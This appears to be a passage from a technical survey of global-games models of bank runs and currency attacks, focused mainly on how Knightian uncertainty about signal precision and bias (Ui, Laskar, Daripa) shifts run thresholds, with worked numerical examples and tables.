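If τ is fixed, sufficiently precise private signals always satisfy this condition. But suppose the public signal is the price of an asset that pays θ, and the lenders trade this asset before deciding whether to roll over. The supply of the asset is random, so they cannot tell whether a high price reflects good signals or scarce supply. The noise in the price is then

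τ = (risk aversion) × (standard deviation of supply) × σ².

People with better signals trade more heavily on them. If σ halves, they respond four times as strongly to a gap between their signals and the price, so random supply moves the price only a quarter as much. In the table, risk aversion and the standard deviation of supply are both 1.

| Private noise σ | Number of equilibria if public noise is fixed at 1 | Noise in the price | Number of equilibria if the price is the public signal |
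|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | several | 9.00 | one |
| 1.0 | one | 1.00 | one |
| 0.7 | one | 0.49 | several |
| 0.5 | one | 0.25 | several |

More precise private signals now have the opposite of their effect in the original theory, because the public signal's precision then rises even faster than theirs. Atkeson's objection therefore holds even when the price is far from revealing everything.

A bank's shares are also worth more if there is no run. When Angeletos and Werning let the asset's payoff depend on how many people attack, the price itself can take several values. If the price is high, people hold back from attacking, which makes the asset worth that price.

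Whether several equilibria survive as private noise vanishes depends on what the traded asset pays. If it pays θ plus some unrelated risk, the price may stay noisy however precise the private signals become, in which case a single equilibrium returns in the limit. This exception does not apply to an asset whose payoff depends on the attack, which more closely resembles a bank's shares.

### Measures that reveal what the authorities know

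Morris and Shin calculate that a charge on withdrawals lowers the run threshold, assuming that depositors learn nothing from the charge. If an authority sets the charge after finding out how weak the bank is, depositors can draw conclusions about the bank from it.

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) gives this first move to a policymaker who knows θ. She can raise the cost of attacking, at a cost to herself. If θ is very low, saving the status quo is not worth the expense. If θ is very high, few people will attack anyway. People can therefore infer from an intervention that θ is somewhere in between, and with that knowledge they can coordinate on more than one response.

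In one equilibrium people ignore the measure, so the policymaker never uses it. In the others they hold back only if the measure reaches a level they all expect, so a weaker one achieves nothing. The threshold then falls to the policymaker's cost of taking the expected measure. Suppose the threshold without intervention is 0.7. If people expect a measure that costs her 0.4, every policymaker with a θ above 0.4 survives, but if they expect one that costs 0.6, only those with a θ above 0.6 do.

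The threshold can thus lie anywhere from just above 0 up to 0.7, and the policymaker has to match the market's expectations instead of shaping them. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. It can arise even if the measure is not public and each person sees it with private noise. A central bank therefore cannot tell from the structure of the game alone whether emergency lending will calm depositors or look like a sign of distress.

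### Repeated attacks and visible queues

Depositors who do not run today can run tomorrow, after seeing what happened. Rey noted that in Morris and Shin's model, anyone who observes the share of depositors who ran can work out θ exactly. If θ changes slowly, public information becomes more precise over time and may eventually become too precise for the model to have a single equilibrium.

Depositors can also learn from the fact that a bank has survived so far. In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan model people who collect information and act over many periods. They find that several equilibria can arise under the same assumptions about information that guarantee a single equilibrium when people act only once.

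The rollover game with collateral worth c = 0.7 illustrates this. Suppose good public news lowers the threshold to 0.55 in the first round, and the bank survives. Everyone now knows that θ is above 0.55, so nobody fears that some lenders will refuse to roll over whatever the others do. One equilibrium of the second round is for everyone to roll over. If lenders have meanwhile received very precise private signals, they put little weight on the old public news, and there is also an equilibrium in which a second attack brings down banks with θ below about 0.7.

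Depositors may also watch one another while a run is forming. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) models a queue outside a bank that has not yet opened. People can join or leave until nobody wants to move. Each receives a noisy private signal of how far the share of depositors in the queue exceeds the share the bank can withstand. Several equilibria exist if the precision of this signal is above 2π, that is, if its standard deviation is below 0.40. Several equilibria can therefore exist even when depositors misjudge the excess by more than a third of the bank's depositors.

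Precise private signals about other people's actions allow multiple equilibria, whereas precise private signals about θ leave only one. When the queue grows, depositors see it and join, and others then see them. Grafenhofer and Kuhle contrast this with models in which the first people to withdraw cannot change their minds. Watching them only tells a depositor more about θ, so precise private observation still leads to one equilibrium.

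Angeletos and Werning find that if the signal about the size of the run is public, several equilibria return when either that signal or the private signals about θ are precise enough. They acknowledge that the usual rules of game theory don't let people react to simultaneous actions, but they report similar results when some people move early and the rest see a noisy public signal of those early moves.

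### Depositors with a common source

Information can circulate within a group of depositors without reaching the rest. For example, many of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors relied on their venture capitalists for financial news. Sverchkov and Wang (2025), in *Deposit Clustering*, divide a bank's depositors into K communities of equal size. Members of a community share the same error about θ, and each also has a tiny error of her own. The tiny errors ensure a single switching point for any K, and a depositor at that point still holds the Laplacian belief about how many others will run.

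The switching point nevertheless rises as the number of communities falls. Sverchkov and Wang illustrate this with a bank where the gain from staying instead of running is

(1 + θ)(1 − n/1.5) − 1.

If the community errors are equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½, the switching point is 0.5 − (1 − 1/K)/12.

| Number of communities | Switching point |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.433 |
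| 2 | 0.458 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

In this bank each withdrawal does more damage when θ is high, because it removes money from a better investment. If depositors' errors are independent, few of them run when θ is high, which makes staying more attractive. Depositors who all rely on one source run when it understates θ by enough, even if the bank is strong. A depositor at the switching point expects the same θ and the same number of runners on average in both cases, but with a shared source she can no longer expect high returns to coincide with few withdrawals.

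The effect of sharing information on the switching point depends on the payoffs. In Morris and Shin's linear game, where the gain from staying is θ − n, a withdrawal reduces that gain by the same amount at every θ, and grouping depositors would not move the switching point.

Sverchkov and Wang conclude that a bank with branches in many places is less exposed to runs even if its loans are no better diversified. Rules that split an international bank into separate national subsidiaries have the opposite effect. Depositors have no reason to correct the problem themselves, because sharing a source with their neighbours lets them predict what their neighbours will do.

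### Private signals about a sunspot

Global games ruled out sunspots by giving people private signals about fundamentals. In Mitkov's (2025) *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, everyone knows the fundamentals, but each depositor sees a slightly different version of a sunspot, an event that matters only because others may react to it. The model also requires a defender, such as a policymaker who can reschedule a bank's payments during a run. Depositors cannot see the defender's choice when they decide, and the defender cannot commit to it in advance.

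Suppose running costs a depositor 0.2 and brings her a gain g if at least half the others run. The defender prepares more thoroughly when he thinks a run is more likely, so let g = 1 − q, where q is the probability of a run. If everyone sees the sunspot exactly, a depositor who knows a run has started will join it if g is at least 0.2, so any q from 0 to 80 per cent can be an equilibrium.

When depositors observe the sunspot with a little private noise, a depositor at the switching point holds the Laplacian belief about how many others will run. She gives a successful run a probability of one half, so she is indifferent when ½(1 − q) = 0.2. The only possible probability of a run is therefore q = 60 per cent. If runs were less likely, the defender would prepare less and the depositor would want to run, and if they were more likely, she would want to stay.

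Mitkov's model thus replaces the threshold for θ with a definite probability of a run that changes smoothly with fundamentals. This may suit economists who think the timing of panics is partly random. But the result holds only if depositors react to the sunspot. They may all ignore it, and the model does not determine whether they will.

### Other small changes in beliefs

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a more general objection in 2007. They proved that if the set of possible beliefs is rich enough, then for any action that survives elimination under common knowledge, some very small change in beliefs makes it the only action that survives. Private noise about θ is one such change, and other small changes select other outcomes.

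In the two-player game with θ = 0.4, Carlsson and van Damme's noise makes both players withdraw. Suppose instead that the players' beliefs form a chain. A player at step 0 is convinced that staying is best whatever the other does. A player at step 1 knows that θ is 0.4, but thinks the other has a 70 per cent chance of being at step 0 and a 30 per cent chance of being at step 2. Staying is worth at least 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 to her, so she stays. A player at step 2 thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to be at step 1, so she stays too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. At step 1,000 a player knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on for hundreds of levels. Her beliefs are as close to common knowledge as those in the game with noise, yet the only surviving choice is to stay.

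Woodford had made a related point in the discussion of Morris and Shin's paper, arguing that some small departures from common knowledge leave several equilibria in place. Morris and Shin agreed, but Shin replied that their kind of noise is special because it leaves people uncertain in equilibrium about what others will do.

*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016), a later defence of the approach Yildiz had criticised, makes this more precise. It traces the selection to rank beliefs, meaning how likely each player thinks it is that her signal is higher than another's. In a global game with little noise, a player thinks she is about equally likely to be the more optimistic or the more pessimistic of the two. In the chain, every player after step 0 thinks the other player is probably closer to the person who is sure to stay.

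It is natural to assume even rank beliefs when depositors have no reason to think themselves better or worse informed than the rest, but dropping common knowledge does not by itself imply such beliefs. If every depositor in the linear game believed that 70 per cent of the others had heard worse news than she had, the switching point would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, however small the noise.

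## Knightian uncertainty about the quality of the signal

A depositor can work out how many others are likely to run only if she knows how accurate everyone's signals are. Someone who has heard a rumour about her bank, or has tried to make sense of its accounts, rarely knows this. She may know only a range for the typical error. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, which Takashi Ui first circulated in 2009 and published in 2025, adds this Knightian uncertainty to global games. The players know only that the precision of their signals lies in an interval, and they judge each action by its lowest expected payoff over that interval (the maxmin rule). Ui finds that this uncertainty leads more players to choose the safe action. For a bank's creditors, the safe action is usually to withdraw, so doubt about the quality of information can cause a run even if the information has not got worse.

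### Doubt about the facts and doubt about other people

Ui introduces the idea with a small investment game. Many people decide whether to invest in a project. An investor gains 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and anyone who stays out gets 0. The project succeeds only if more than two thirds of the people invest and the state of the world is good, which has a probability of one half. Without further information there are two equilibria. In one, everyone invests and each expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. In the other, nobody invests, because a lone investor would be certain to lose 1.

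Each person receives a private signal, good or bad, that matches the true state with probability p. Signal errors are independent, so in the good state a share p of people see a good signal. Ui lets p lie anywhere between 0.5, where the signal is uninformative, and 1, where it is always correct. A range as narrow as 0.6 to 0.7 leads to the same outcome.

A person with a bad signal assigns probability 1 − p to the good state. She does not know p, so she repeats the calculation for every value in the range, which theorists call prior-by-prior updating. Even if everyone else invests, she expects 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. This is 0.2 if p is 0.6 but −0.1 if p is 0.7. Under the maxmin rule, she considers only the lower figure, so she stays out.

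A person with a good signal thinks the state is probably good, but she can work out that nobody with a bad signal will invest. If p is 0.6, only 60 per cent of people see a good signal even in the good state. This is less than the two thirds the project needs, so it fails whatever the state. In this worst case she is certain to lose 1 if she invests, so she stays out too.

Nobody invests, although people who knew p could have invested at either end of the range. If they knew it was 0.6, everyone could invest, and even those with bad signals would expect to gain 0.2. If they knew it was 0.7, those with good signals could invest and expect to gain 1.1. Not knowing p rules out both outcomes, because people with bad signals fear that the signals are accurate, while people with good signals fear that they are not.

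Ui calls doubt about the state fundamental ambiguity and doubt about what others will do strategic ambiguity. A person with a good signal knows how everyone responds to each signal but not how many people received each one, so she faces strategic ambiguity. She is also unsure what the others believe about the state, what they think she believes, and so on. In this example half the people have a reason to stay out whatever the others do, whereas in a global game only the few with extreme signals do, and their choice affects everyone else through strategic ambiguity.

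### The highest switching point wins

The same reasoning applies to the linear game with public news, in which staying pays θ + s − 1 and withdrawing pays 0. Let the public news have mean y and precision η, and let all the other depositors switch at a signal k. If private signals have precision ξ, a depositor with signal x values staying at

π(x, k; ξ) = m − Φ(√(ξ(η + ξ)/(η + 2ξ)) × (k − m)), where m = (ηy + ξx)/(η + ξ).

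Here m is her estimate of θ, and the term after the minus sign is the share of others she expects to withdraw. The precision affects both. She calculates this value for every ξ in the interval and stays if the lowest is at least 0. A common switching point k is therefore an equilibrium if

min over ξ of π(k, k; ξ) = 0.

Suppose that each precision in the interval would give a single switching point if depositors knew it. Ui shows that the equilibrium switching point under ambiguity is the highest of these. If k is above all of them, staying is worth more than 0 at every precision, so its worst case is also positive. If k is below the highest one, at least one precision makes staying worth less than 0, which is enough for a maxmin depositor to withdraw.

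The next table gives the switching points for a public precision of 2.

| Public expectation of θ | Depositors know that ξ is 2 | Depositors know that ξ is 1 | Depositors know only that ξ is between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Depositors who know that their signals are poor rely more on the public news, so most of them stay when it is good and leave when it is bad. Ambiguity raises the switching point in both rows. When the public news is good, a depositor cannot safely disregard a disappointing private signal, because its precision might be 3. When the public news is bad, she cannot safely trust an encouraging signal, because its precision might be only 1.

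Known low quality and ambiguous quality can therefore have opposite effects. Low quality favours whichever action would be best for someone who has only the public news and expects half the others to stay, while ambiguity favours the safe action. In an ordinary global game, a constant payoff gives an action no such advantage, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Under the maxmin rule, players evaluate each action at the precision that is worst for it, and precision makes no difference to an action with a constant payoff.

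### How the proof works

Ui first checks that strategic complementarity still holds under the maxmin rule. If more depositors stay, staying becomes more valuable at every precision, so its lowest value across precisions also rises. Eliminating strategies from below and above therefore still ends at the lowest and highest equilibrium switching points. If the equilibrium condition has only one solution, only one strategy survives elimination.

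Maxmin players are hard to analyse because they may use one precision to value staying and another to value withdrawing. Ui handles this with "fictitious games", in which players value staying with a fixed precision ξ₁ and withdrawing with a fixed precision ξ₀, which may equal ξ₁. Because the precisions are fixed, there is no worst case to find, and each fictitious game has an ordinary equilibrium condition. Assume that this condition has a single solution, k(ξ₀, ξ₁), above which staying is better and below which withdrawing is better.

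In the real game, the gain from staying is the lowest value of staying minus the lowest value of withdrawing. Subtracting the lowest value of withdrawing leaves the largest possible gain, so the real gain equals

min over ξ₁ of max over ξ₀ of the gain in the fictitious game (ξ₀, ξ₁).

Each fictitious gain, drawn as a curve against k, crosses zero once on its way up. The lower edge of a set of such curves also crosses zero once, where the last of them does, and the upper edge crosses where the earliest of them does. Ui applies this fact twice, which gives a unique switching point:

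k\* = max over ξ₁ of min over ξ₀ of k(ξ₀, ξ₁).

If withdrawing is the safe action, ξ₀ makes no difference. Each fictitious game is then an ordinary global game with a known precision, and the formula gives the highest of their switching points. If staying is the safe action, it gives the lowest.

People who dislike ambiguity sometimes prefer to randomise because mixing bets can hedge, just as holding both bets on Ellsberg's second urn guarantees 100. A depositor with a safe action, however, gains nothing by tossing a coin between that action and staying. The safe action's payoff is constant, so the worst case of the mixture always lies between that payoff and the worst case of staying.

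### Lenders who do not know how noisy their signals are

In the rollover game refusing is the safe action, because it brings in the collateral value c whatever happens to the bank. Lenders who know the standard deviation of their noise, σ, switch at c + σΦ⁻¹(c), and the run threshold is c. If they know only a range for σ, they use the highest switching point in that range. The share who refuse at any given θ still depends on the true noise, so the run threshold θ\* solves

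Φ((highest switching point − θ\*) / true σ) = θ\*.

If c = 0.7 and the true noise is 0.1, lenders who think σ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 switch at 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.524 = 0.805 instead of 0.752. At θ = 0.74, the switching point is 0.65 standard deviations above θ, so 74 per cent of the signals fall below it. This share matches θ, so the run threshold is about 0.74. The table gives the result for other ranges.

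| Collateral value c | True noise σ | Values of σ that lenders consider | Switching point | Run threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 only | 0.752 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | almost 0 to 0.1 | 0.752 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.805 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1.224 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 only | 0.195 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.195 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.33 |
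| 0.3 | 0.2 | almost 0 to 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.37 |

Known noise left the run threshold unchanged because lenders demanded better signals but the signals were also more spread out, and these two effects cancelled. With ambiguity, lenders demand better signals to guard against noise that may not exist. If the true σ had been 0.2 in the third row, the effects would have cancelled completely and the threshold would have stayed at 0.70.

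A lender's worst case is a noisy signal in one half of the table and an almost exact signal in the other. With c at 0.7, she rolls over only if she is 70 per cent sure that the bank will survive. Her signal must be well above the run threshold, and the noisier it might be, the less sure of survival she can be. With c at 0.3, a survival probability of 30 per cent is enough, so a lender at the switching point has a signal below the run threshold and rolls over in the hope that it is wrong. If the signal might be almost exact, then in her worst case the bank has no chance of surviving. At c = 0.5, lenders switch at 0.5 whatever the noise, so ambiguity about the noise has no effect.

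Doubt can also raise the run threshold far more when c is high. An earlier version of *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, from 2021, shows that no range of precisions can push the threshold above one half if c is below one half, but that the threshold can come arbitrarily close to 1 if c is above one half. When c is only just above one half, a large increase would require lenders to consider enormous errors. With c = 0.51 and true noise of 0.1, for example, doubt over the range 0.1 to 1 raises the threshold only from 0.51 to 0.53.

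Ui concludes that, to prevent a crisis when c is above one half, the authorities should convince lenders that their information cannot be very inaccurate. When c is below one half, they should convince lenders that it cannot be very accurate. In both cases, it also helps to remove lenders' doubt about how accurate their information is.

An authority could easily give the wrong reassurance, because the dividing line depends on the survival probability that lenders require. That probability equals c only if lenders lose everything in a failure. In the earlier example, collateral is worth 0.7 but a failed bank still repays 0.5, so the required probability is only 40 per cent. The harmful doubt is then that signals may be almost exact, although the value of the collateral alone would suggest the reverse. Lenders may also treat the reassurance as news about the bank, the problem that Angeletos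 and colleagues found with emergency measures.

### Depositors whose payoff from running is not quite safe

In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a depositor who tries to withdraw may find that the money has run out, so withdrawing is not strictly a safe action. But its payoff depends only on how many others withdraw, not on θ, and Ui argues that this is enough to treat it as safe when the prior is flat. A depositor at the common switching point then holds the Laplacian belief whatever the precision of the signals, so withdrawing has the same expected payoff at every precision.

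The value of waiting varies with the precision of the signals. Waiting pays well if θ is high and few people run, and these two conditions occur together. If signals are noisy, θ may be much higher than a depositor's signal suggests, and she would then collect a large share of a good project. An almost exact signal rules that out, so in the linear example with r = 1.28, her worst case is that the signals are very precise.

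Suppose depositors share a switching point and the true noise is ±0.1. If they know this, they switch at 0.648, and the bank runs out of money when θ is below 0.61. If they think the noise could be anything from almost nothing to ±0.1, they switch at 0.692, and the bank runs out of money when θ is below 0.65. If the noise were almost nothing and they knew it, the bank would run out of money when θ is below 0.69. The bank in this example is therefore safest when depositors have noisy signals and know exactly how noisy they are. Ui reaches the same conclusion by combining his result with Iachan and Nenov's finding about signals known to be of low quality.

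Ui's uniqueness theorem does not cover Goldstein and Pauzner's bank, however. An ordinary global game needs only the gain from staying to rise with θ and with the number who stay. Ui needs more, because the worst case for staying may involve a different precision from the worst case for withdrawing. He assumes that the payoff from staying rises with both and that the payoff from withdrawing rises with neither. Once the bank has run out of money, the payoff from withdrawing rises with the number who stay, which breaks the second assumption. Ui relies on the similarity of the two arguments instead of giving a full proof for this case. He also suggests a way to relax the assumption, using Pawel Dziewulski and John Quah's method for ranking sets of beliefs from worse news to better.

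### Why the same doubt protects a currency

Speculators deciding whether to attack a fixed exchange rate face a similar coordination problem, but their safe action is to do nothing, whereas a depositor's is to withdraw. To attack, a speculator borrows the currency and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less after the central bank gives up the fixed rate. She pays a fee whether or not the attack succeeds, but gets 0 for certain if she does nothing. Ambiguity makes doing nothing more attractive, so fewer speculators attack.

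The contrast does not come from the stakes, which are the same in both games. Suppose an attack costs 0.3 and brings in 1 if at least a share θ of speculators take part. An attacker then gains 0.7 if the fixed rate collapses and loses 0.3 if it survives. Compared with rolling over, refusing to do so leaves a lender with collateral of 0.7 better off by 0.7 if the bank fails and worse off by 0.3 if it survives. Both games therefore have a threshold of 0.70 if everyone knows the noise.

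Suppose the true noise is 0.15, but people know only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Lenders judge rolling over by its worst case and refuse at signals below 0.805. Speculators judge attacking by its worst case and attack only at signals below 0.752. The bank fails if θ is below 0.72, while the currency collapses only if θ is below 0.68. The thresholds differ because the action with a constant payoff is leaving the bank in one game and not attacking the currency in the other.

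Ui applies this to the collapse of the Thai baht in 1997. Speculators attacked the currency three times between November 1996 and May 1997. The central bank spent its foreign reserves defending it and hid the losses by selling dollars in the forward market, where sellers promise to deliver later. After the third attack, it ordered commercial banks to stop lending to non-residents, which hurt foreign speculators. In June, Thais also began to sell baht, and on 2 July the government let the currency float. Speculators did not know how large the reserves were, so in Ui's model fewer of them attacked. He infers that the baht would have fallen much earlier if the central bank had published the losses.

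That inference is plausible, but it does not depend on ambiguity. The hidden losses also made the reserves look larger than they were, which alone would have deterred speculators who took the published figures at face value. The order to the commercial banks made attacks harder as well. The episode is therefore consistent with Ui's account, but also with simpler ones.

The theory implies that when a central bank has to defend both a currency and a banking system, vague figures about the country's finances may deter speculators but frighten the banks' creditors.

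### One equilibrium where there had been three

Ambiguity can also remove the multiple equilibria that imprecise private signals allow. With a public precision of 2 and a public expectation of 0.48, depositors who know that their private signals have a precision of 0.37 can settle on a switching point of −1.5, −0.2 or 3.2. On average, 14 per cent of the patient depositors withdraw if the switching point is −1.5, and 93 per cent if it is 3.2.

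If depositors know only that the precision of their signals lies between 0.37 and 0.56, the two lower switching points disappear. A depositor with a signal of −1.5 would stay if she knew that her signal was very imprecise, because the public news and the expectation that others will stay would outweigh it. If its precision might be 0.56, she has to give the bad signal more weight, and in her worst case she loses money by staying. She therefore withdraws, which gives depositors with slightly better signals a reason to withdraw too. This continues until the switching point reaches 3.2.

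Ui proves more generally that if the public expectation is below one half, a wide enough range of precisions always leaves a single equilibrium, whether the range is wide because the signals might be very precise or because they might be very imprecise. The possibility of very precise signals rules out equilibria in which nearly everyone stays, and the possibility of very imprecise ones removes the reason to trust an encouraging signal.

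This uniqueness is less welcome than the kind that precise signals bring, because the surviving equilibrium is the one with the most withdrawals. In the example, it comes close to a run by everyone. As the lowest precision that depositors consider approaches zero, the switching point and its response to public news both rise without limit, so a small piece of bad news can cause a large change in behaviour.

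The result also depends on the public news being bad. If the public expectation is 0.52 instead of 0.48, the same range of precisions leaves three switching points. With good public news, depositors who expect others to stay are willing to stay even in the worst case, so ambiguity does not remove the better equilibrium.

### How much depends on fearing the worst

The run threshold in the rollover example was 0.99 because lenders allowed for noise of 1, ten times the true figure. They would have behaved the same way if they had thought that value barely credible, since the maxmin rule ignores how plausible each precision is. Prior-by-prior updating adds to this effect because players keep every precision in the set, even after a signal that fits some of them badly.

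A milder rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, goes by the name of smooth ambiguity preferences. A lender attaches a weight to each precision, works out the expected payoff v of an action at each one, and averages the values of

φ(v) = −e^(−αv)/α.

This function is concave, so a bad expected payoff lowers the average by more than an equally good one raises it. The parameter α measures how much she dislikes ambiguity, and the rule approaches maxmin as α goes to infinity. Ui expects ambiguity to have weaker effects under this rule and leaves the analysis to later work.

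A simplified version of the rollover game shows roughly how much weaker. Let c be 0.7 and the true noise 0.1, and suppose lenders give equal weight to σ being 0.1 and σ being 0.2.

| How lenders treat ambiguity | Run threshold |
|---|---|
| They know that σ is 0.1 | 0.700 |
| They do not mind ambiguity (α close to 0) | 0.718 |
| α = 10 | 0.720 |
| α = 100 | 0.732 |
| Maxmin | 0.740 |

Nearly half of the rise from 0.70 to 0.74 occurs even if lenders do not mind ambiguity, because they allow for the possibility that the noise is 0.2 when it is not. If the noise had turned out to be 0.2, the same lenders would have had a threshold of 0.682, so their uncertainty makes no difference on average. Only a dislike of ambiguity raises the threshold overall, and in this example it has to be strong to matter much. Ui's result is therefore more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its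 size.

Ui also takes the range of precisions as given, so his model can show what happens when ambiguity increases but can't explain why it increases. In practice, the range would depend on what banks and regulators publish, and it might narrow as creditors learned from experience. He suggests studying authorities that choose how much ambiguity to create, as other theorists have done for a sender facing a single receiver.

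His examples also assume that everyone's signals have the same precision, so a lender who fears that her own signal is poor must fear the same about everyone else's. Laskar (2012), in *Ambiguity and Coordination in a Global Game Model of Financial Crises*, objected that people get different information and interpret it in their own ways. If the quality of signals is uncertain, there is little reason to assume it is the same for everyone.

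Ui replies that his general theorem allows a player's own precision to differ from that of the others, and that the direction of the effect stays the same. The size can change a great deal. In the rollover game with c = 0.7, suppose each lender thinks that her own σ and the others' σ could each be anything from 0.1 to 0.2. In her worst case, her own signal is now poor, so she cannot rely on good news, and the others' signals are accurate, so more of them refuse to roll over when the bank is just below their switching point. Lenders then switch at 0.958 instead of 0.805. If everyone's noise is in fact 0.1, the run threshold is 0.85, compared with 0.74 when lenders assume that all signals are equally good.

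## Knightian uncertainty about one's own bias and about the bank's assets

Ui's lenders do not know how large their errors are, but they assume that the errors average zero. A lender may doubt that too, because the analyst she relies on may consistently overrate or underrate the bank, and she may be unable to tell which. Laskar turned his objection to Ui into a model of such doubts, in which each lender's signal may carry an unknown bias and the two lenders' biases may differ.

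### Two lenders who may each be misled

Two lenders face the same payoffs as in the rollover game, where refusing brings in collateral worth c. The project always fails if θ is below 0 and always succeeds if θ is above 1. In between, it succeeds only if both lenders roll over. Each lender's signal is

x = θ + bias + noise,

where the noise is equally likely to take any value between −δ and δ, independently for each lender. A lender knows only that each bias lies somewhere between −b and b, and she follows the maxmin rule.

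A bias in the signals does harm only if the lenders don't know it. If everyone knew that both signals ran 0.02 too high, the lenders would raise their switching point by 0.02 and nothing else would change. When the bias is unknown, a lender considering rolling over acts as if the worst were true of each signal. For her own signal, the worst is that it is b too high, because θ is then lower than it looks and the other lender has probably seen a lower signal too. For his signal, it is that it is b too low, because this makes him more likely to refuse.

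This changes her belief about what he will do. In an ordinary global game, a lender whose signal is exactly at the common switching point thinks the other is equally likely to roll over or refuse, and unknown precision alone does not alter this. In Laskar's worst case, the other lender's signal is above hers only if his noise exceeds hers by more than 2b. The probability of that is

q = ½(1 − b/δ)²,

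which is below one half for any positive b and reaches zero when b equals δ. She is indifferent when her overall chance of success equals c. Solving this condition gives the switching point:

- if c is below q, x\* = δ − b − 2δ√(2(q − c))
- if c is between q and 1 − b/δ, x\* = 1 − δ − b + 2√(b² + 2δ²(c − q))
- if c is at least 1 − b/δ, x\* = 1 − δ + b + 2δc.

With noise of ±0.1, collateral worth 0.3 and a bias of at most 0.02, q is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 and the first line gives 0.1 − 0.02 − 0.2 × √0.04 = 0.04. The table repeats the calculation for other maximum biases. Its last column assumes that neither signal is actually biased.

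| Largest possible bias | Belief that the other rolls over | Switching point | No crisis can happen if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.03 | 0.245 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the lenders switch from rolling over at almost every θ between 0 and 1 to refusing at almost every one. This happens when b is about 0.0225, where q falls below the collateral value, c = 0.30. Well inside the range from 0 to 1, θ has no effect on success, so rolling over is worth q at any common switching point. While q is above c, rolling over is better at all of these points, so the switching point falls until it nears 0, where the project may fail whatever the lenders do. Once q is below c, refusing is better, and the switching point rises until it nears 1.

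Nearly all of this effect comes from doubt about how the two signals compare. If the lenders knew they shared the same bias but didn't know what it was, the worst case would be that both signals were 0.03 too high. Then q would stay at one half, and the switching point would rise only from −0.03 to 0.00.

This uncertainty also changes which outcome is selected when signals are almost exact. Under Carlsson and van Damme's theorem, both lenders roll over if c is below one half. If the possible bias shrinks in proportion to the noise, they roll over only if c is below q. Laskar (2014) concludes in *Ambiguity and perceived coordination in a global game* that a little uncertainty therefore tends to select the outcome that is worse for both lenders.

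The jump depends on having only two lenders. In the rollover game with many lenders, a stronger bank can withstand more refusals, so a loss of confidence raises the run threshold gradually. With the same collateral and noise, and no actual bias, the threshold is 0.30 without ambiguity, 0.48 if lenders allow for a bias of ±0.02, and 0.58 if they allow for ±0.03. The effect is still large, since a possible bias a fifth as large as the noise raises the threshold by more than half.

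### The case for transparency

Laskar advises public authorities to make statements that lenders cannot interpret in different ways, and to publish information that reduces doubt about the fundamentals. In his model, the first part of this advice matters more. Doubt about whether a report is 0.03 too optimistic has little effect if all lenders read the report in the same way, but it can stop nearly all lending if each lender relies on her own reading.

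The model leaves out a drawback of such reports. It assumes that lenders have a flat prior and receive no public news, but a clear and precise public statement gives them common information, which can bring back multiple equilibria. A statement that removes each lender's doubt about the others may therefore make a good outcome possible but not certain.

Laskar also warns that the advice depends on the kind of crisis. In a currency crisis, speculators who doubt that others have seen the same evidence are less willing to attack, so transparency would help them coordinate. This reinforces the reversal Ui found for unknown precision.

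People facing Knightian uncertainty may also be optimistic rather than pessimistic, and *Ambiguity, Pessimism, Optimism and Financial Crises in a Simple Global Game Model* allows for both attitudes. It finds that a liquidity crisis with pessimistic lenders works like a currency crisis with optimistic speculators, and vice versa, so a change in market sentiment can have opposite effects on the two kinds of crisis.

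### Why pessimistic lenders keep raising their cut-offs

In the 2007–08 financial crisis, lenders refused to roll over short-term loans against subprime mortgages and then against assets with no direct link to housing. Daripa (2015), in *Too Unexpected to Fail*, attributes the spread to doubts about bias. In the model, an intermediary such as a bank needs one unit of funds and can replace part of any withdrawn loans from its own stable funds. Its lenders are maxmin decision-makers. The largest possible bias, b, stays fixed as the noise becomes very small.

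Each lender then thinks that θ may be b lower than her signal, and that the others see θ almost exactly. If the others roll over at signals above some y, she expects the bank to survive only if θ is above y. In her worst case, θ is above y only if her signal is above y + b, so she sets her cut-off there. Since every lender wants a higher cut-off than the others, no common cut-off can satisfy them all. The cut-offs rise until they reach fundamentals so good that a lender would roll over even if nobody else did.

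For example, suppose the bank owes each lender 1.25 if its project succeeds, which happens with probability θ. A lender who refuses to roll over keeps 1, and one who rolls over gets θ if the bank has to liquidate. Whatever the others do, refusing is better below θ = 0.80 and rolling over is better above 1. If the bank's own funds cover half of what it needs, the run threshold is 0.89 without ambiguity and rises to 1 if every lender allows for bias.

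Lending can stop even if only some lenders have these doubts. If 20 per cent of lenders have them, the threshold is 0.91, and if 40 per cent do, it is 0.96. Lending stops entirely once the share of doubtful lenders exceeds the share of the project that the bank can fund itself, which is 50 per cent here. Stable funds therefore protect a bank against ambiguity as well as ordinary coordination failure.

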